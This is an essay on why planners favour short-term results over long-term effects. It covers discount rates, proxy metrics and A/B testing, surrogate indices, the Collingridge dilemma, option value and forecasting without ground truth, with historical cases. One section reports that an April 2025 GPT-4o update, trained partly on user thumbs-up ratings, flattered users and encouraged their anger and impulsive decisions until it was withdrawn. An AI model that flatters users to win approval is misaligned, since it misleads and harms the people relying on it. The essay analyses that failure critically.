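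These problems were small and random, which probably made a short horizon look better than it would elsewhere. Each action could lead to half of all the situations, so the effect of any one choice was hard to distinguish after a few steps. But many decisions about technology are important because their effects last.

Lefebvre and Durand directly measured how far ahead a planner needs to look. They built on *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016), which studied how much is lost by planning only a few steps ahead with an accurate model. One measure is how much the choice of action can change the chances of what happens next. If it changes nothing, the planner can safely consider only immediate rewards. For example, a website that recommends films can consider each recommendation on its own if it doesn't affect how people respond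 to later ones. The more a choice affects later situations, the larger the possible loss from ignoring them.

They also describe a result that resembles the shop's planning horizon. With a limited number of situations and actions, there is always some value of γ above which giving more weight to the distant future doesn't change the best policy, even with an accurate model. Their own results suggest that a shorter horizon may help most when the planner can't fully observe its situation, which is normal outside a computer simulation.

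People planning for a technology rarely have even 2.5 observations of each choice they might make, so they have good reason to distrust a detailed plan that depends on a model being right for 30 years. But those years still matter to the decision. A city can plan its bus routes over a short horizon because it can redraw them, but if it used the same horizon to decide where to build a railway, it would leave out most of the railway's effects.

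## Why short-term results displace long-term effects

A city choosing where to build a railway may have good evidence about the line's later effects and still decide based on the next few years. Planners often do this because they count later effects for less than present ones, rely on whatever they can measure soonest, or work for employers who reward early results. Each reason needs a different remedy. For example, a lower discount rate won't get a manager to plan further ahead if she expects to lose her job over this quarter's profits.

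### Counting later effects for less

Economists usually compare a future benefit or harm with a present one by working out its present value:

present value = future amount ÷ (1 + r)^h

Here h is the number of years ahead and r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future benefit or harm counts for less than a present one. The table gives the present value of a harm of 100.

| Discount rate | In 10 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
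|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 61 | 37 |
| 3% | 74 | 23 | 5 |
| 5% | 61 | 9 | 0.8 |

A government that used a 1% discount rate would pay about seven times as much to prevent the harm in 50 years as one that used 5%, even if both accepted the same forecast. If a government thinks the two rates are equally likely to be right, it should average the present values they give rather than use 3%. For the harm in 100 years, that average is about 19, compared with 5 at a 3% rate, because nearly all of the average comes from the 1% rate.

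Discounting money has a simple justification. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, $8.7 million set aside today will pay a repair bill of $100 million in 50 years. But this works only if somebody sets the money aside and money can repair the damage. Another reason to discount is that people may be richer in 50 years, in which case losing a dollar will hurt them less.

Discounting wellbeing itself, which means counting the same suffering for less because it happens later, is much harder to justify. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. A toothache in 50 years will hurt as much as one today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death now would outweigh 39 billion deaths in 500 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

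One argument for discounting the future is that future people may never exist, which supports a low rate. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used 0.1% a year for this reason, which corresponds to roughly a 10% chance of extinction within a century. Kenneth Arrow worried that if every generation counts equally, people today may have to save an enormous share of their income, because so many later people would benefit. He thought morality could not demand that much. His concern is a good reason to limit what one generation has to give up, but it doesn't show that later suffering matters less.

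Some planners raise the discount rate because distant forecasts are unreliable. This adjustment is crude because some subjects are much easier to forecast than others over the same period.

Present bias, unlike discounting at a steady rate, leads people to break plans they still agree with. Suppose a water company can spend 80 on repairs that will save it 100 a year later, and its directors count everything after the current year at 70% of its value. They put off the repairs because they would spend 80 now for a saving they value at only 70. Repairing next year looks worthwhile because both amounts are in the future, so they value the cost at 56 and the saving at 70. They schedule the work for next year, then put it off again when the time comes. With a steady discount rate, they would have either made the repairs or decided that they weren't worth making. Directors who know they have this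 problem can commit themselves by signing the repair contract a year in advance.

### Measuring what comes quickly

Even a planner who gives future outcomes as much weight as present ones needs evidence, and evidence about early results arrives first. A proxy measure is a measurement available soon that is used in place of a more important outcome that takes longer to observe. For example, a school might use test scores to judge how well it prepares children for adult life.

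Online companies depend on proxy measures. They run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a service to randomly chosen users and compare the results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 such tests a year, and some run over 100,000. A typical test lasts three days to three months, but the companies care most about results over quarters and years.

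A short test of advertising on Google's search pages can miss a long-term loss. More ads bring in more money at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them. Suppose a page carries 10% more ads and users eventually become 12% less likely to click on each one. An early test would show 10% more clicks, but clicks would eventually settle about 3% below their original level (1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97).

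In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) summarise how they measured this learning at Google. Running an ordinary A/B test for longer wasn't enough, because the new page's immediate effect on clicks varied with the season and with other changes to the system, and this variation could hide the slower change in users' habits.

Their solution was to show both groups the same page after the test ended. Any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had seen before. The drawback was that they learned nothing until the end, often after several months. They therefore added a group that saw the new page for only one day, with different members each day. On any given day this group and the long-term group saw the same page, but only one of them was used to it, so the researchers could follow the learning as it happened. (They tracked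 browser cookies, not named people.)

Hohnhold and colleagues plotted how users' willingness to click on ads responded to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. Each time, it moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper they were summarising, attributes these shifts to the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on, including the pages the ads led to. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The researchers, who worked for Google, report that this was good for both users and the business, but they don't state in their summary how much money the company gained.

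Even their studies, which usually lasted about three months, may have been too short to measure some effects. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at Pandora, an internet radio company, in which the effects of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between two months and one year. They also describe a test in which YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

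### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its ChatGPT chatbot, within days of releasing it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time.

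According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores the model's answers during training and adjusts the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

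A small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and went ahead. Its release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up score contributed. The short length of the tests also seems to have been only part of the problem. If two days of wider use were enough to reveal the flattery, the A/B test probably failed because it measured the wrong thing, and running it for six months might not have helped. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but its promise to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good addresses the failure more directly.

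### Rewards for early results

Managers sometimes knowingly accept a long-run cost. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and 78% said they would give up some economic value to make their company's earnings look smoother.

They also asked what the company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss its earnings target. Eighty percent agreed that it might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% that it might delay a new project even at a small loss of value. Only 8% agreed that it might change its accounting assumptions, even within the rules. Among technology firms, 90% agreed that they might cut such spending and 72% that they might delay a project.

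Most executives said that meeting targets earned investors' trust and supported the share price. More than three-quarters mentioned managers' reputations, while only 40% mentioned bonuses. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Many defended the practice as the lesser evil, because investors tend to assume that a healthy company can always find the money to hit its target, so even a small miss can make them suspect hidden problems and sell. If executives are right, an individual company gains little by ignoring its target.

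Executives at the 46 privately owned firms in the survey gave similar answers about cutting spending and delaying projects, so the stock market can't be the whole explanation. These executives were far more likely than those at public companies to mention the conditions attached to their loans.

Only about 10% of the people approached took part in the survey, and executives reported what they might do, not what they had done. The sacrifices they would accept were mostly small or moderate, so the survey doesn't show that companies routinely do serious damage to their long-term prospects. But people rarely exaggerate this kind of behaviour about their own company.

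Competition can produce the same result even when nobody is impatient or misinformed. Suppose firms A and B are developing the same product, and each can either release it now or spend another year testing it. The numbers are each firm's total profit, including profit from later years.

| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A hurries | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

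If B waits, A earns 4 by hurrying and 3 by waiting. If B hurries, A earns 2 by hurrying and 1 by waiting. A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both hurry and earn 2, although each would earn 3 if both waited. Better forecasts wouldn't help, because both firms already know the outcome.

They may do better if they expect to face the same choice many times. Suppose each firm waits as long as the other does, but hurries ever after if the other hurries once. If a firm gives each round w times the weight of the one before, waiting is at least as good as hurrying when

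3/(1 − w) ≥ 4 + 2w/(1 − w)

This gives w ≥ 1/2. If hurrying alone earned 10 instead of 4, w would have to be at least 7/8. Waiting is therefore hardest to sustain when the firms are impatient or the prize for being first is large. It cannot be sustained if the winner will take the market for good, since there is no next round. Waiting also requires each firm to be able to see what the other is doing.

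A government could change the choice by charging a firm 1.5 towards the damage if it releases early. Waiting would then earn more than hurrying whether the other firm waits (3 against 2.5) or hurries (1 against 0.5), so both would wait. A firm that only promises to pause still faces the original payoffs. Not every market rewards early release. A carmaker that sells an unsafe car may lose more on recalls than it gained by being early.

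### Predicting long-run effects from early results

When evidence of a long-run effect is slow to arrive, planners can try to predict the effect from several early measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method, which needs an experiment with early results and an older data set that followed other people long enough to record the long-run outcome.

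1. In the older data, the researcher works out how to predict the long-run outcome from the early measures and people's backgrounds. The prediction is the surrogate index.
2. The researcher then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. The estimated long-run effect is the average index of people who were offered the programme minus the average index of those who weren't.

Suppose a school wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils graduate. In an experiment, smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older data, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.3 percentage points higher. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

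The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the programme affects the outcome only through what the early measures capture. If small classes also teach children to work with others, and that helps them graduate, an estimate based on test scores will leave out that effect. The early measures must predict the outcome equally well in both data sets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. People inside and outside the programme must also be similar at the start, as they are when researchers assign them at random.

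Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, 4,405 welfare recipients were in the programme and 1,040 in the comparison group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points. Without using this result, the researchers tried to predict it from Riverside's early results, with data on 13,725 people in three other places as the older data set. The table compares their estimates with the effect on employment over that early period.

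| Data used | Effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 6 years | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After 18 months, the index gave an estimate close to the true long-term effect, while the effect measured up to then was nearly twice as large. Riverside had pushed people to take any job they could find, so the early gains were large and then faded. The index accounted for the fading because it had been fitted to nine years of other people's employment records.

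The test was slightly easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the first 18 months, which were already known. But the 18-month index was also close for the remaining seven and a half years. It implied an average effect of about 5.0 points, and the true average was about 5.3.

Other checks were less reassuring. With 18 months of data, surrogacy passed a statistical test but comparability failed. Without the surrogacy assumption, the researchers could say only that the effect on employment lay between a fall of 19 points and a rise of 12, so the precise estimate depends heavily on that assumption. They could test it only because they already had the long-run results, which people who need the method don't have.

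### How the prediction fails

An index can fail when people start aiming at the measures in it. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If past ads were informative, people who clicked on them were probably interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. But a misleading ad can attract many clicks from people who will never buy. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index helps, because raising both measures is harder without real interest.

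A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave a similar example. A company might find that people who use its service after seven days are likely to be using it after 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. More people would use the service after seven days, but that would no longer indicate the same likelihood of use after 60.

Hidden differences between people cause errors too. Someone with a lot of free time may use a service heavily this week and be more likely to use it next year. An index fitted to such data will overestimate what the company can achieve by increasing this week's use. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the worst case, in which a change increases early use but drives people away in the long run. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes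 a way to correct for hidden causes.

Tests at companies have been fairly encouraging over short periods. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used a surrogate index based on 14 days of Netflix data to predict results at 63 days. Its conclusions matched those from the actual 63-day results about 95% of the time. But the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results would have supported launching. Overall agreement was probably so high because many tests showed no clear effect at either point. In another business test, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index matched the effect on 18-month revenue after the first month, but choosing a policy by its effect on early revenue brought no detectable improvement.

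For a new technology, the main obstacle is the lack of older data. To predict effects over 30 years, a researcher needs records of people who were first studied at least 30 years ago, before the technology existed. The researcher could use records about an earlier technology instead, but would have to assume that the two technologies affect people in the same way.

### When a short view is right

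If nobody can estimate the distant effects well, judging by early results may be the best option. Suppose a planner has to choose between two policies, and an early measure has a correlation of 0.6 with their long-run effects, while a direct forecast has a correlation of only 0.3. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the planner will pick the better policy about 70% of the time using the early measure and about 60% of the time using the forecast. A planner who cares only about the long run should then use the early measure. The case for doing so is even stronger if the planner can revise the policy often.

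Experience at online companies gives this argument some support. Most participants in the workshop thought early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, the early value of the outcome they cared about. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later reversed.

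These companies mostly looked weeks or months ahead, and they usually stop experiments that start badly, so they know less about how those would have turned out. Participants named exceptions, including changes to content quality and games that drive players away by charging them too aggressively. In such cases the early gain comes with harm that people notice only later, so a planner who suspects this should run at least a few long experiments.

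Poor foresight can't excuse every short-term decision. An executive who cuts maintenance to meet a quarterly target can know that machines wear out, even without a 30-year forecast.

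## Acting before a technology's effects are known

Nobody has much experience with a new technology's effects until many people use it, and by then it may be hard to change. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, governments could easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

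In 1900, a city council could have kept cars off most streets without upsetting many people, but it had no evidence that cars would cause smog or draw shopping out of town. By 1960 it had plenty of evidence, but thousands of residents couldn't get to work without driving.

### Why change gets harder

A firm that has built a factory for petrol engines will lose money if the government bans them, so it will probably fight the ban. Standards also make change harder because they tie many products together. A railway that changes the width between its rails must also replace or convert its trains, which will then no longer run on its neighbours' tracks. Users also come to depend on the technology. A family that bought a house far from the nearest shop can't easily give up its car, even if it would have been just as happy in town had cars never spread.

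*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes other obstacles to controlling technology that Collingridge identified and later researchers have mostly neglected. Competing firms or countries may all try to improve the same design and stop looking for alternatives. The experts who know a technology best often work for the organisations that promote it and tend to be too optimistic. In the 1930s, one scientist so dominated research on lead in the environment that his findings resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

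Forecasts can make the problem worse. Energy planners who fear a shortage may assume that demand will grow quickly and build power stations to match. Once electricity is plentiful, people find uses for it, so demand does grow and the forecast seems to have been right. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. It makes building another large power station seem safer than saving energy.

A government that knows what to change also needs the technical skill, legal authority and political support to change it, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma.

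### Choices that people can correct

Collingridge thought people would always make mistakes, so his main remedy was to prefer technologies that let them find mistakes quickly and fix them cheaply, rather than to forecast better. He called the expense of fixing a mistaken decision its control cost. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they abandon it.

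He also listed warning signs that a technology will be hard to correct: it takes a long time to build, comes in large units, needs a lot of capital and depends on specialised infrastructure. He found these signs in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, among others. An electricity company that builds ten small power stations one after another can fix a flaw in the third before it starts the fourth. If it builds one huge station, it may discover the flaw only after spending all the money.

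The ten small stations will probably cost more in total, since large ones are often cheaper per unit of electricity. If they cost 20% more, the ability to stop or change course may be worth paying for when the design is untested, but may not be when engineers have used the design for decades.

Genus and Stirling admire this approach but find gaps in it. Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say, but he didn't explain how to identify them or give them real influence over powerful firms. Their more serious objection is that he favoured small steps, while some problems, such as climate change, seem to need fast and extensive change. They say in his defence that small steps can add up to a large change, but accept that this doesn't fully answer the objection.

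His advice to avoid decisions that people can't take in small steps is too strong. Some projects, such as the Channel Tunnel, are of no use until they are finished. Avoiding a new technology also usually means keeping an old one. A country that delays solar farms because it is unsure of their effects may burn more coal in the meantime.

### What it is worth to wait

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when the development couldn't be undone. If the planner may later learn how much the wild land is worth, preserving it for now has extra value because it keeps the choice open. An ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves this value out, even for a planner who doesn't mind taking risks.

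The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose that deploying it now brings an immediate benefit of 5. Later it will turn out either well, bringing a further 20, or badly, causing a loss of 20. The chance that it turns out well is 60%. Deploying now is worth, on average,

5 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 9

A planner who waits gives up the 5 but can deploy only if the news is good, which is worth

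0.6 × 20 = 12

The option to wait is therefore worth 3. Economists also use a second measure, quasi-option value, which is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait (Traeger, 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). Without news, that planner could expect only 4 from deploying later (12 − 8). News raises this to 12, so it is worth 8. Subtracting the 5 lost by waiting gives 3 again.

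Now suppose the planner can undo the deployment for 2 before the loss occurs. Deploying now is then worth

5 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 2 = 16.2

| Plan | If it turns out well | If it turns out badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 25 | −15 | 9 |
| Wait for the news | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Forecast perfectly, with no way back | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Deploy now, and undo it for 2 if necessary | 25 | 3 | 16.2 |

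Being able to undo a deployment can substitute for foreseeing its effects. In this example it is even better than a perfect forecast, because in the bad case the planner keeps the early benefit of 5 and gives up only 2 to escape the loss. A forecast would be of no use to this planner, since the best choice would be to deploy whatever it predicted.

Deploying now is the better plan as long as the cost of undoing it stays below 12.5. But Collingridge argued that this cost tends to rise as people use a technology. If it starts at 2 and doubles every year, it passes 12.5 after about two and a half years, so deploying early makes sense only if evidence of harm would appear before then. The planner also has to notice that evidence in time. With only an even chance of noticing, deploying now is worth 12.6, barely more than waiting.

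The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, points out that waiting has quasi-option value only if there is uncertainty, something irreversible and an opportunity to learn. If people can discover a technology's effects only by using it, a planner who waits learns nothing, and waiting is worth 4 instead of 12.

A planner can get the news by running a trial. If the planner first deploys a tenth of the technology, with a tenth of the early benefit and a tenth of the possible loss, the plan is worth 0.5 + 12 − 0.8 = 11.7, almost as much as waiting for news that arrives without a trial. But trials are less useful for effects that appear only at full scale. For example, planners would have learned little about suburbs from a town where one household in ten owned a car.

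Regulation can also be hard to undo. To comply with a rule, firms may have to buy equipment that has no other use, and they can't recover the money if the government later drops the rule. Option value can therefore be a reason to delay either the rule or the technology, depending on which would be harder to reverse.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to limit the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build one. In 1933, soon after escaping the Nazis and arriving in England, he began thinking about how to release the energy in atoms. He realised that if one particle hitting an atom released two more, a chain reaction might follow. According to Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He warned of explosives many thousands of times more powerful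 than ordinary bombs.

In 1935 Leo Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to consider action "premature" until it was too late, much the same dilemma that Collingridge described in 1980.

Leading British physicists didn't support him, with good reason. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out that the patent relied on a kind of reaction nobody knew existed. Szilard had a good general idea, but the mechanisms he was considering would not have worked, so he could not have told his colleagues which results to hide.

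That changed when scientists discovered at the end of 1938 that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Szilard quickly saw that a chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough new neutrons. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, a leading physicist in Paris, and suggested that such results might be kept out of journals. He called the letter a precaution and promised to send a cable if the Americans decided anything. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium did release neutrons.

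At the end of March, Szilard and his friends cabled a detailed plan for secrecy. Prominent British physicists supported it, but Joliot refused. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

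According to Weart, the French team believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared losing credit and funding if others published first, and a mistaken news report had suggested that Americans already had. In his correspondence with Szilard, Joliot accepted an agreement in principle but argued that it had to cover every laboratory that could do the work. This was a reasonable objection, since any laboratory outside the agreement could publish and take the credit.

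Secrecy worked better in 1940, with the war under way. Enrico Fermi, Szilard's colleague in New York, reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon was unsuitable. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. By the summer of 1940, American physicists were checking one another's papers and holding back the sensitive ones.

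Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace, who studied the episode for an AI safety institute, was more cautious. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Her view is easier to defend, since the German programme had many problems besides its choice of material.

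Szilard foresaw the bomb 11 years before the first one existed, but he took his most useful action only about five years before it existed, when he knew which measurements mattered. His early thinking still helped by preparing him to recognise the importance of splitting uranium. Wellerstein adds that the physicists who set up the secrecy system expected it to be temporary. It grew into the wartime system and outlasted the war, so even a precaution can become hard to reverse.

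### The Asilomar conference

In 1974 the Stanford scientist Paul Berg and ten other researchers called for a voluntary pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might infect laboratory workers and perhaps give them cancer. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, applied for a patent on the technique only that year, so hardly any industry existed yet to resist the pause.

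Biologists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the meeting shaped the safety levels that laboratories use for such experiments. It also led scientists to develop organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as scientists gained experience.

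This was close to what Collingridge would have recommended. A short pause did little harm, and scientists could loosen the restrictions if the danger turned out to be small. The organisers also had an easier task than Szilard, since their countries weren't about to go to war and they were asking for a delay rather than permanent secrecy.

It is harder to tell whether the rules prevented any harm. The outbreaks people feared did not happen, but they might not have happened even without the rules. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* points out that the meeting also left out some risks, including biological weapons. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting's legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, more than any specific rule.

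The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own strict rules for university laboratories, and the state's highest court upheld them against a challenge from industry. The biotechnology company Biogen then chose Cambridge for a pilot plant. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), a University of Kent workshop report, says Biogen did so because the rules were clear and consistent. The city later became the world's leading centre for biotechnology. This is good evidence that early rules need not drive an industry away. It only weakly supports the idea that they attract one, because Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT.

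### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal mainly regulated AI according to its use, banning a few uses and placing strict duties on high-risk ones, such as choosing between job applicants. The Commission had foreseen that employers and public bodies would use AI to make important decisions about people.

The approach was less suited to a model that can write a poem, fix a computer program or rank job applicants. Such a model has no single use, so its developer didn't clearly belong in any of the categories. After ChatGPT became popular, lawmakers added duties for the developers of general-purpose models. This was fairly easy because the Act was still a draft and didn't become law until 2024.

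The high-risk duties have taken longer. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties on hiring systems will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Lawmakers moved faster against a harm they could already see, and the same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

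Delaying rules may be sensible if regulators use the time to learn how to write better ones, particularly since firms can't recover what they spend on complying with bad rules. But the EU has delayed only the duties for high-risk systems, not their use, so employers can keep installing hiring systems. In the option value example, this is closer to deploying now and facing a rising cost of undoing it than to waiting for more information. Nobody can yet tell whether the high-risk duties will prevent harm, because they haven't taken effect.

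### How rare are successes?

Three cases can't show how often early action works, and Ord (2022) warns against treating even the history of the atomic bomb as a guide to other technologies. AI Impacts looked for more examples in its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), specifically cases in which people had tackled a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without wide concern among scientists, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether their efforts were working.

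One researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them out of 10. Nearly half of the score depended on how many years ahead people had acted, and almost a quarter on how little feedback they had. AI Impacts had already studied Szilard's actions, which scored 7.2. None of the 20 new leads scored higher, and Asilomar scored 5.7. AI Impacts found no clear examples but thought six cases deserved more research, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a project to protect encryption from quantum computers.

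The highest-scoring lead, at 7.1, was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin could make bacteria resistant to it. AI Impacts dated the warning more than 20 years before the first documented resistance. That overstates the gap, because Fleming said in the same lecture that microbes had already become resistant in the laboratory and occasionally in the body.

The scores measure how early people acted and how little guidance they had, not whether they succeeded, so they can't provide a success rate. They are also very rough. More than half of the leads have estimated ranges that extend above Szilard's score.

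A longer list of famous cases would be as selective as the lists of famous forecasts. In a comment on the online essay *Can we know what to do about AI?*, the researcher Carl Shulman noted that many examples of foresight are known because the people involved were right or had a large effect. The list would probably leave out many failures, and perhaps some successes, since a prevented disaster leaves little evidence.

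In the survey, even people who seemed to be preparing blindly usually had some feedback. Switzerland planned its mountain defences while watching other countries fight, and officials preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. AI Impacts suggests that either feedback is common, so people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too, or AI is unusual in offering very little. Developers already learn from the failures of today's systems, but those lessons will help with later systems only if the later systems fail in similar ways.

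## Forecasting questions that take decades to settle

Forecasters learn from feedback too. They can correct a bad habit within days when forecasting tomorrow's rain, but may not live to see how their forecasts for 2056 turn out. The people who gave 25-year forecasts in 1988 had to wait until 2013 for the last answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) add in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good early proxies are hard to find for disasters that could end humanity. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge a forecast before anybody knows the outcome.

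### Scoring people against other forecasters

One way is to let other people's forecasts stand in for the missing outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose this procedure:

1. The organiser recruits people who have forecast well before and divides them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts the same thing, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.
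3. The organiser finds the median (middle) forecast of each team.
4. Each forecaster earns more the closer their own forecast is to the other team's median.

A forecaster who wants the prize has to guess what the other team will conclude. If she expects them to aim for the truth, she should too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

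Forecasters rewarded for agreeing can also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if their forecasts of pandemic deaths match. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Nobody gains by departing from what the other two write, so all three outcomes are stable. If everyone knows that one of them always does the modelling, and that modelling leads everyone to the same answer, only 500 million is stable. It is doubtful that modelling would lead everyone to the same answer about the next century, since careful people often disagree about it.

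The scoring also gives people a reason to ignore private knowledge. A forecaster who has read an important article in a little-known language should ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The researchers tested the idea in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly split the participants into three groups. They told the first that the most accurate forecasters would win $100 prizes, the second that the prizes would go to whoever came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), and the third that the winners would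 be chosen at random.

On the main measure, where lower is better, people trying to match the panel did about as well as people trying to match the outcome (−0.52 against −0.53). Both did better than the lottery group (−0.34), and the superforecasters did much better than everyone else (−0.87). On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought likely, people trying to match the panel did slightly worse than those trying to match the outcome.

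The result is encouraging, but the participants were predicting a separate panel's answers rather than one another's, so they could not coordinate on a low-effort answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, therefore describes the experiment as closer to a different method, proxy scoring. The outcomes were also less than four weeks away.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

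A second study used two real teams. In August 2020, about two dozen proven forecasters estimated how many people COVID-19 would kill in the United States that year, and how many it would kill under each of 13 policies, such as a federal mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings).

Their overall forecast was much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by late September.

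The teams' agreement could not have revealed this error. Suppose each forecast equals the truth plus an error s that everyone shares and an error e that they don't. The gap between a forecaster and the other team is then

(truth + s + e₁) − (truth + s + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

When two teams are scored against each other's forecasts, neither gains by correcting an error they share. A forecaster who privately expected 379,000 deaths would have done better to write 280,000 if she thought the other team would. Two teams of energy forecasters who both extended past growth before the 1973 oil embargo would have scored very well against each other.

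Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong forecasting records are unlikely to share a large bias. But the COVID forecasters had such records, and nobody has a comparable record on questions that take decades to settle. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the typical difference at about 15%.

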